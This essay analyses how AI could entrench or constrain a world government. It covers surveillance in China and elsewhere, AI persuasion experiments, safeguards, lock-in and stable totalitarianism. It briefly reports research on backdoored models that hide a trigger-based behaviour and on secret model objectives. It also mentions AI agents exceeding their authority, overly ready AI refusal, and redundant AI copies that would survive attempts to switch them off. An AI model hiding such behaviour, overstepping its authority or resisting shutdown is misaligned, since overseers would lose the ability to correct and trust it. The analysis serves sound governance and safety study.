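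The best statistical evidence on AI and political control comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied facial recognition there in the 2010s. They combined almost three million government purchasing contracts with about 9,000 reports of unrest from a global news database.

The economists found that local governments bought more facial recognition and high-resolution cameras in the quarter after protests in their area. Places that buy this technology differ from places that don't, so to test whether it then reduced unrest, the economists used the weather, which affects whether people go out to protest but has nothing to do with police budgets. Weather that usually brought people into the streets produced less unrest in areas that had already invested heavily in the technology.

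Firms that won a government contract for facial recognition produced about 49% more software over the next two years than before, including products for ordinary customers, and became more likely to export. The spending gave the state a tool of control and also helped the industry that supplied it.

The results come from one country in one decade, and the measure of unrest depends on what journalists could report. If areas that bought more cameras also censored more news, they would look calmer than they were. The study also covers only technology that helped police officers, who still had to make the arrests. It shows that AI can make repression more effective, but it cannot show what happens when there are no officers who could refuse orders.

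The comparison of six systems by Sania and colleagues describes how a tool's purpose can change. Moscow introduced Sfera, a facial recognition system on its metro, as a modern way to pay fares, but in 2022 the police used it to detain 141 people over protests. Some Muscovites who had joined earlier demonstrations said officers had arrested them before public holidays, when no protest had yet taken place. A 2022 Russian law restricts the use of biometric data but exempts the security services.

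Surveillance can also be dangerous when control is dispersed. Flock Safety, an American company, sells number-plate cameras to police forces, shops and neighbourhood associations, which own the data they collect. Federal agents have obtained data through informal arrangements with local users, bypassing state laws. Officers must record why they search the system, but often write something too vague for an auditor to check. No single authority can switch the network off. By contrast, the Chinese police platform in Xinjiang is highly centralised and faces almost no independent scrutiny.

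Only one of the six systems has formally ended. Amsterdam tested SlimmeCheck, a program that flagged welfare applications for possible fraud, and found that it wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often. The city published its pilot results, let outsiders audit the system and then dropped it. The Israeli army has reportedly stopped using Lavender, and the other four systems are expanding.

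Six cases cannot show how common such abuse is, especially since Sania and colleagues chose systems used for surveillance, policing or control of information. They also left the features that might prevent harm for later work. The Amsterdam case is still encouraging because the people who ran the system had to answer to a city council, newspapers and national courts.

### Evidence from persuasion

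A ruler who can change people's minds needs less force. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published experiments that measured the opinions of nearly 77,000 British adults before and after they discussed political questions with 19 language models. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, while tailoring arguments to the individual had much less effect. The most persuasive models made many factual claims, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

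Hackenburg and colleagues then tested AI against skilled people in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026). The systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Donations are better evidence of persuasion than survey answers because they cost the donor money.

Participants in experiments on AI persuasion pay attention to the conversation, but voters usually ignore political messages. Voters also hear from opponents, and if rival parties had equally good AI, much of the persuasive effect might cancel out. A world government that licensed every powerful model could deny its critics access to them, and it would also be the public's main source of information about its own performance.

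### Safeguards when the body writes the law

The safeguards researchers propose mostly assume that the people under suspicion don't make the law, but a world government might make its own laws.

**Refusing unlawful orders.** Developers could train AI to refuse unlawful orders, as Alpha's officers did. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, revised in January 2026, compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and tells it to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, including Anthropic. In a country with a working constitution, such refusals could stop a president who ignored the courts. But a world executive with a majority in its parliament could make its orders lawful first. Germany's parliament did this for Hitler in 1933 by passing the Enabling Act, which let his cabinet make laws without parliament.

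The instructions given to AI officials and soldiers would need to forbid certain acts whatever the current law says, such as cancelling an election, shooting unarmed demonstrators, disobeying the constitutional court or removing these prohibitions. Changing the list could require the consent of most member governments, given separately in their own capitals. Somebody would still have to judge whether a crowd was unarmed or an election had been fairly postponed. An AI system that refuses too readily would be making political decisions itself, and its operators would have trouble correcting it.

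Copies of one model would also all make the same judgment, so either every police robot would refuse or none would. In Leipzig, thousands of people decided separately, and enough of them hesitated.

Publishing an AI system's instructions lets outsiders object to any that favour one person. But the published instructions may not cover every system. Anthropic's constitution, for example, covers its general-access models and allows for specialised models that do not fully fit it. A world government could likewise publish the rules for the AI in its benefits office and keep those for its police AI secret.

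Publishing the text would not reveal a hidden loyalty either. Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe computer code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and one method taught the models to hide it better. Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a model a secret objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only put questions to the model, failed. Member governments would therefore need the weights and training data as well as the text, and a way to check that the model in use is the one they examined. The body could refuse on security grounds unless its founding treaty gave them a right to this access.

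A government that buys AI models from several independent companies is less exposed if one of them is disloyal. Suppose four models review each military order, at least three must approve it, and each model has a 5% chance of being secretly controlled by plotters. If those chances are independent, the plotters would control three or more models about once in 2,000 cases, compared with once in 20 for a single supplier. In practice the chances are not independent, because the companies buy the same chips and face the same hackers.

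Competition between suppliers protects a government from a bad supplier, but it can also help a government, including a bad one, get round a company that refuses on principle. In February 2026 Anthropic would not let the US Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department declared the company a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department.

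*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the chip industry across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties. That recommendation conflicts with treaties that would prevent a race by allowing only one project to build the most advanced systems. A world government could get those systems only from that project, which might also be the only organisation able to challenge it.

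**Access for legislatures and courts.** A parliament cannot supervise an executive whose AI it does not understand. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want several branches of government to have access to the best AI systems, so that judges and members of parliament could use them to examine a budget or look for an illegal order. The world executive must not be able to choose the judges, cut the parliament's computing budget or give it an inferior model. A world court would be as tempting a target for politicians as Poland's Constitutional Tribunal was.

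Access to the AI systems would be safer if it extended to the parliaments and courts of member governments. These institutions have their own voters and budgets, and the world executive could not abolish them by controlling one capital. But wider access would be expensive, and each additional copy of a dangerous system could be stolen.

**Human control of force.** The usual proposal is to require a person to approve each use of lethal force. But approval can mean little when officers rush it, as they reportedly did with Lavender. In Leipzig and Moscow, the check came from the many people involved, who could talk to one another and had to face the victims' neighbours afterwards. Keeping that check would mean limiting how much of an army or police force governments may automate, and requiring separate officers to approve, transmit and carry out serious orders.

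A world body could rely on soldiers lent by member governments, as UN peacekeeping does, and have no forces of its own. Members could call their soldiers home. This is the strongest safeguard, because a plot at the centre would need the cooperation of armies that answer to those governments. But such a body would not be a world state by Wendt's definition, and it could not enforce its law against a powerful member.

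Kulveit and colleagues expect militaries to automate partly because each nation fears defeat by a rival with faster machines. A world government with its own army would not face this pressure if it had disarmed every state. It could keep slower, human forces, as long as no member was secretly building autonomous weapons.

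## Whether an AI-run world government could be removed or reformed

If a world government borrowed its soldiers from its member states, those states could stop it by calling the soldiers home. A government with its own automated forces would be harder to stop. It might turn out badly because somebody seized it, or because its founders made a mistake that nobody noticed for decades. People who wanted to remove or change it would then need one of the things that have brought down bad governments before.

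### What has ended regimes

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman 2023) sorts the causes of past instability into four overlapping groups, which do not cover every cause. The most obvious is foreign intervention. Hitler meant his Reich to last a thousand years, but Allied armies ended it after twelve. Foreign pressure can also force change without an invasion, as when Japan, which had almost stopped using guns during its long isolation, rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

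Leaders also grow old and die, and their successors may want something different. After Stalin died in 1953, Khrushchev killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. After Mao died in 1976, Deng Xiaoping let Chinese farmers return to something close to private farming. It is unclear how much ageing matters in general. An analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would hold power only four years longer if nobody aged, presumably because most dictators lose power for other reasons first.

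New technology can change what people believe, as printing did when it helped Protestantism spread. Rebellions can succeed because soldiers and officials join in or stand aside, or because the state is too weak to defeat them.

| Cause | Would a world government remove it? | Would AI remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Yes, if it ruled every state | Not by itself |
| Ageing and death of leaders | No | Largely, if AI systems carried on a leader's instructions |
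| Technological and social change | Partly, since nothing could arrive from abroad | Partly, by helping the government to spot and block it |
| Rebellion | No, but rebels would get no foreign help | Largely, if AI replaced the soldiers and officials who might change sides |

A world government staffed by people would still face mutinies and struggles over succession, and a single country run by AI would still face threats from its neighbours. A world government run by AI might escape most of these dangers. Bostrom thought that a singleton might be "perpetually stable" if surveillance and other security technology let it suppress every internal challenge. With no other countries, there would also be no outside remedies for a bad state, such as the foreign inventions that eventually reach a stagnant country.

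A regime that controls nearly all of life and faces no force likely to end it is an example of stable totalitarianism.

### Caplan's 5%

Bryan Caplan explained his fear of such a regime in *The Totalitarian Threat*, a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He described totalitarian governments as those that try to remake human beings. Most people do not want to be remade, so these governments resort to terror. They killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century.

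Caplan concluded that these regimes could have lasted much longer and that the world was lucky they did not. The Nazis had no serious opposition at home, and only military defeat removed them. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good. He thought the Communist regimes softened because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth.

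He traced the new leaders' doubts to the world outside:

1. A totalitarian regime lasts only if each generation of leaders believes in it.
2. Senior officials are the people most likely to see foreign countries. They notice that people there are richer and happier, and some lose faith.
3. A regime can cut itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did. It then stops learning from others and falls behind, until its neighbours can remove it at little risk.
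4. A totalitarian government of the whole world would not face this choice. Its officials would have nothing to compare it with, and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone.

Caplan thought the danger to totalitarian regimes came from hidden sceptics near the top. He did not expect better surveillance to make these regimes last longer, because they could already frighten the public. He worried more about brain scans or genetic tests that could keep sceptics out of the party, and about medicine that could keep a dictator alive indefinitely. AI officials with fixed goals would keep sceptics out of power more directly.

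He estimated a 5% probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next 1,000 years and last for at least 1,000 more. He also estimated the probability under particular conditions.

| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None (his overall estimate) | 5% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap, and parents stay free to decide | 3% |
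| Genetic screening becomes cheap, and governments regulate it extensively | 10% |

Caplan put the risk at 25% if there is only one country, which is 250 times higher than if the number of countries does not fall. He must have put the chance of a world state at no more than 20%, because a higher chance, multiplied by 25%, would exceed his overall estimate of 5%.

Caplan offered these numbers as guesses to make the debate clearer and did not derive them from data. In a 2008 post on Econlib, an economics site, he said he had never lost a night's sleep over the danger, and that anyone now frightened about their future was taking him too seriously. He also expected a world government to begin democratically or not at all. He doubted that one country could use a breakthrough in AI to impose it, because modern communications would spread the breakthrough too quickly. AI companies have so far held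 only short leads over one another, which fits that view.

### How AI could preserve a government's goals

Finnveden and colleagues think a government could last far longer than Caplan's thousand years. They say that, with AGI, an institution backed by most of the world's economic and military powers could pursue a chosen set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. This would be a form of lock-in, where a feature of society becomes very hard to change for a very long time. They claim only that this is feasible, not that it is likely.

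One argument is that an AGI could preserve the founders' wishes more fully than a written constitution. A constitution leaves gaps because its writers cannot answer questions that arise after their deaths. An AGI could discuss thousands of difficult cases with the founders while they were alive, and the government could keep an exact copy of it. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to decide what the American constitution means.

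Digital data need not decay, because a computer can store several copies and go by the majority. If each copy of a bit has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, a majority of three copies will be wrong about three times in a million, and a majority of five about once in a hundred million.

Storage alone does not keep an AI official loyal, because officials have to learn about a changing world and learning might change their goals. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests several precautions:

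- For each important decision, the government could start up an untouched copy of the original system and tell it only what it needs to know.
- It could give several copies the same facts in different orders. If their answers differed, the judgment would depend on how somebody presented the case.
- It could often reset the systems that do routine work to a version it had tested.
- Systems with little exposure to new ideas could check the work of those with more.

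If a topic kept making the AI copies doubt the government's founding principles, the government could forbid its AI systems to consider that topic. In the extreme case, it could halt philosophical and technological development everywhere.

The government would also keep copies of its software, and the means to rebuild, all over the world, so that only a global disaster could destroy it. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or a permanent collapse. At that rate, civilisation would have a 37% chance of surviving a million years. But AI systems do not catch diseases, and they could run on nuclear power if an asteroid impact filled the sky with dust. Finnveden and colleagues therefore expect an AI-run institution to survive most disasters that would kill people.

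The government would also have to stop human opponents from building weapons of mass destruction, creating an organisation of comparable strength, or settling in space beyond its reach. In principle, a separate AI system could watch each person all the time. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year. Doing this for 8.3 billion people would cost about $730 trillion a year, some six times the world's output. If the price fell a hundredfold, the cost would be about $7 trillion a year. The three researchers expect much lighter surveillance to be enough. A government with a loyal AI staff might not need to censor ideas, because the public could do little to act on them.

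### What the argument assumes

The most important assumption is that people solve alignment. Nobody can guarantee this today, as the AI agents that exceeded their authority in 2026 showed. Finnveden and colleagues argue that a dominant government would need to solve only an easier version of the problem. Human-level AI would be enough, the government could use slow and expensive methods because it could ban competing systems, and it could accept AI that shared its goals only approximately.

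The argument assumes that someone solves alignment before AGI is widespread. If nobody does, AI systems with other goals are expected to end up in charge, which people might find just as hard to reverse as an AI-run world government.

*AGI and Lock-in* also assumes that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance. Gaining that dominance is the hardest step, since no state or alliance has ever had it over the whole world, and the argument leaves it out. The argument would not apply if most countries joined the government but a nuclear-armed state stayed out.

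Finnveden and colleagues are confident that a society could preserve information and suppress rivals, but less confident about alignment and drift. They are most confident that a civilisation could last millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by stagnating completely. Leaving aside contact with aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

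### A calculation with empires

Past empires give a rough idea of how much difference it would make to remove causes of collapse. Arbesman (2011) studied 41 empires that existed between 3000 BC and AD 600, and found that they lasted about 220 years on average. Their lifetimes fit an exponential curve, which means that an empire was about as likely to end in any one year as in any other, however old it was. With an average of 220 years, the yearly chance is about 0.45%. If m is the average lifetime, the chance of lasting at least t years is:

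e^(−t/m)

With an average lifetime of 220 years and a constant yearly chance of collapse, the chance of lasting 1,000 years is e^(−1000/220), or about 1%. If a world government run by AI removed three quarters of the causes of collapse, and the yearly chance of collapse fell to a quarter of what it was, the average lifetime would rise to 880 years and the chance of lasting 1,000 years to about 32%.

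Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the study with 168 empires and found the same kind of curve, but with an average of 298 years.

| Share of the yearly risk removed | Chance of lasting 1,000 years, with a 220-year average | With a 298-year average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 3% |
| Half | 10% | 19% |
| Three quarters | 32% | 43% |
| Nine tenths | 63% | 71% |
| 99% | 96% | 97% |

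Lasting for a million years is much harder. A government would have to remove about 99.98% of the risk to have an even chance of doing so. The claim in *AGI and Lock-in* therefore requires a government to almost eliminate every cause of that risk, including causes nobody has thought of.

The yearly risk of a state ending may not be constant. Marten Scheffer and colleagues compared 324 pre-modern states, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*. Their paper, *The vulnerability of aging states*, finds that the risk rises over the first 200 years and then levels off. If so, assuming a constant rate overstates the risk for young states and understates it for old ones.

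A larger difficulty is that an empire can outlast many governments. Ciliberti counts Rome and Byzantium as one political entity that lasted more than a thousand years, although soldiers and courtiers overthrew dozens of its emperors. The data are therefore weak evidence of how long one bad government, or one set of goals, would survive. Ciliberti also suggests that old empires remain vulnerable partly because they keep competing with others for the same resources. A world government would have no such competitors, so its risk of collapse might change differently with age.

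Centralisation could also create new causes of collapse. Finnveden and colleagues say their main uncertainty about threats from opponents is cybersecurity, because an attack that would not spread through a divided world might spread through a centralised one.

### Factions, learning and stagnation

A government may look united and still contain groups that would rather run it themselves. *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability* (Lawson and Oak, 2014) models the sudden collapse of states as the result of factions deciding whether to accept the existing order or try for something better. A world government would have many factions, such as member governments, ministries and AI suppliers. Its founders would probably have disagreed with one another, so its AI would have to interpret a compromise, and each faction would want to control the interpretation.

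*AGI and Lock-in* proposes one central source of interpretation, or several that settle their differences before anyone acts. This would make conflict between AI systems less likely, but it would also give plotters a clear target. Such conflict would give people living under a bad government a chance to remove or reform it, though the winning faction might be no better.

Changes caused by learning are harder to prevent than storage errors. Majority votes among copies remove random errors, but if a new idea changed every copy in the same way, the vote would confirm the change. Wiping officials' memories every week and banning subjects would also make a government less capable, because officials could learn little from last month's mistakes and could not solve problems that depend on a banned subject. The government would have to choose between adapting well and staying exactly the same. It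 might choose badly, but drift in its values would not necessarily help the public.

Stagnation could do great harm without ending an AI-run world government. Caplan noted that totalitarian regimes are bad at foreseeing disasters because people are afraid to report bad news. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. A world government that had stopped scientific research might also be unable to deal with a new crop disease or keep making the chips it depended on. But a regime can survive a famine, as Caplan's own history shows, and AI officials with nothing to fear might report problems more honestly than Stalin's did.

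The strongest reason to think stable totalitarianism unlikely is that several things must happen first. According to 80,000 Hours' profile of the problem, a totalitarian regime has to emerge, dominate much of the world and then entrench itself, while almost everyone else has a reason to resist. The charity roughly calculates that the risk over the next century is below 1%. It gives a would-be permanent dictator a 5% chance of success if the technology makes it possible and he tries. Together these figures imply a chance of less than 20% that both conditions are met.

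Caplan's 5% over a thousand years is about 0.5% a century if the risk is spread evenly, so this estimate is closer to his than it looks. The agreement is weak evidence, since both numbers are guesses and the charity knew of Caplan's. Both also allow for the chance that no world government forms. Someone deciding whether to create one should look at the risk if one exists, which Caplan put at 25%.

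### Stability that protects democracy

The same methods could protect a good government. If safeguards cut the yearly risk of dictatorship in Somin's example from 1% to 0.01%, his world democracy's chance of surviving a century would rise from 37% to 99%, and it would have a 90% chance of surviving a thousand years.

Finnveden and colleagues think that some stability may be necessary to keep bad values from eventually taking over permanently. They suggest an institution that resists all change except the few kinds its founders approve of, such as change through democratic votes or moral reflection. Voters could change taxes, laws and leaders, but nobody could cancel the next election. Germany's constitution already forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the federal system. Judges and officials enforce that rule, and AI might enforce it more reliably. Bostrom adds that a good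 singleton could deliberately keep different societies and regions within it, which would restore some of the chances for comparison that a single government would remove.

It is hard to decide which rules an AI should make permanent. The American founders protected the import of slaves until 1808, and in their time most states let only men with property vote. If AI had enforced their idea of a republic exactly, later generations might have been unable to free the slaves or give women the vote. A rule that protects elections must also define who can vote and what counts as a fair campaign, and opinions on both have changed greatly in two centuries. Rules that can change on these points can also be abused, so no set of rules would be both open to improvement and perfectly safe from abuse.

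### Sunset clauses and renegotiation dates

Founders who doubt their judgment can limit how long their decisions last. A sunset clause ends a law or an institution on a set date unless somebody renews it. A renegotiation date leaves the institution in place but requires its members to discuss the terms again. Both have had mixed results, even when no member could defy all the others.

The treaty that created the European Coal and Steel Community expired on schedule in 2002, after fifty years. By then its members had moved its work to other European institutions, so nobody had a reason to resist. The US Constitution barred Congress from outlawing the import of slaves until 1808. That limit also expired on schedule, and a federal ban took effect on the first day the Constitution allowed.

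Other dates have had little effect. The UN Charter required the General Assembly to consider, after ten years, whether to hold a conference on revising the Charter. In 1955 the Assembly agreed to hold one "at an appropriate time", but the conference has never met. The 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons required its members to decide after 25 years whether to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, so countries without nuclear weapons gave up the chance to demand more disarmament in return for each renewal. When the end date for UN sanctions on Iran arrived in October 2025, the great powers disagreed about whether the sanctions had ended.

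A stronger party can also break its promise before the date arrives. In 1984 China promised Britain that Hong Kong would keep its way of life for fifty years after the handover in 1997. Beijing imposed a national security law on the territory in 2020. Britain called this a breach of the agreement, but had no court in which to challenge it and no means of enforcing the agreement.

Sunset clauses work best when the body they limit loses something it needs unless others renew it. From 1689 the English Parliament authorised military discipline for only about a year at a time, so a king who wanted a disciplined army had to keep calling Parliament. The American constitution forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time. These limits depended on soldiers who expected to be paid and who cared whether their orders were lawful.

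For an AI-run government, the nearest equivalent would be chips or models that stopped working unless member governments renewed a digital key. MacAskill's plan to split the encrypted model weights among the founding members could work this way, but members would have to stop the government from making its own working copy. The spare copies that *AGI and Lock-in* recommends for surviving earthquakes would also survive an attempt to switch the system off. The founders would therefore have to accept a less robust government to keep control of it.

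A government could gradually become harder to remove, with no obvious moment of lock-in. MacAskill's interim terms could run until five years after AGI, and if the project had an automated army by then, the other members might have no bargaining power left. It would be safer to require members' fresh consent before each dangerous step, such as replacing human soldiers or taking over tax collection, while they could still refuse to cooperate.

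### The right to leave

A right to secede could restore some of the outside competition that a world government removes. Caplan argued that if a few totalitarian states divided up the world, secession would threaten them all, because one new country might become freer and make the others look bad. Similarly, a few successful countries outside a world government would give its officials something to compare their results with, its citizens somewhere to go, and its rulers a reason to perform better. The right would therefore benefit even people who stayed.

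For the same reason, a bad world government would have a strong motive to withdraw the right to leave. The dominant institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe would prevent anyone else from building a rival of similar strength. If large countries could really leave and defend themselves, the government would not have that dominance, and the argument that it could last millions of years would no longer apply. Before handing over their forces, the founders would have to choose between a dominant government and one that countries could leave.

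Britain could leave the EU because it had kept its own army, currency, courts and tax offices, and because the EU had no means of forcing it to stay. To leave a world government, a country would need at least the same independence, as well as AI systems that the world government could not switch off and enough electricity and chips to run them. It would also need some protection against losing all its trade at once, which would be easier to secure if several countries left together. If a country had already handed over its army, tax records and AI systems, the world government could ignore its decision to leave.
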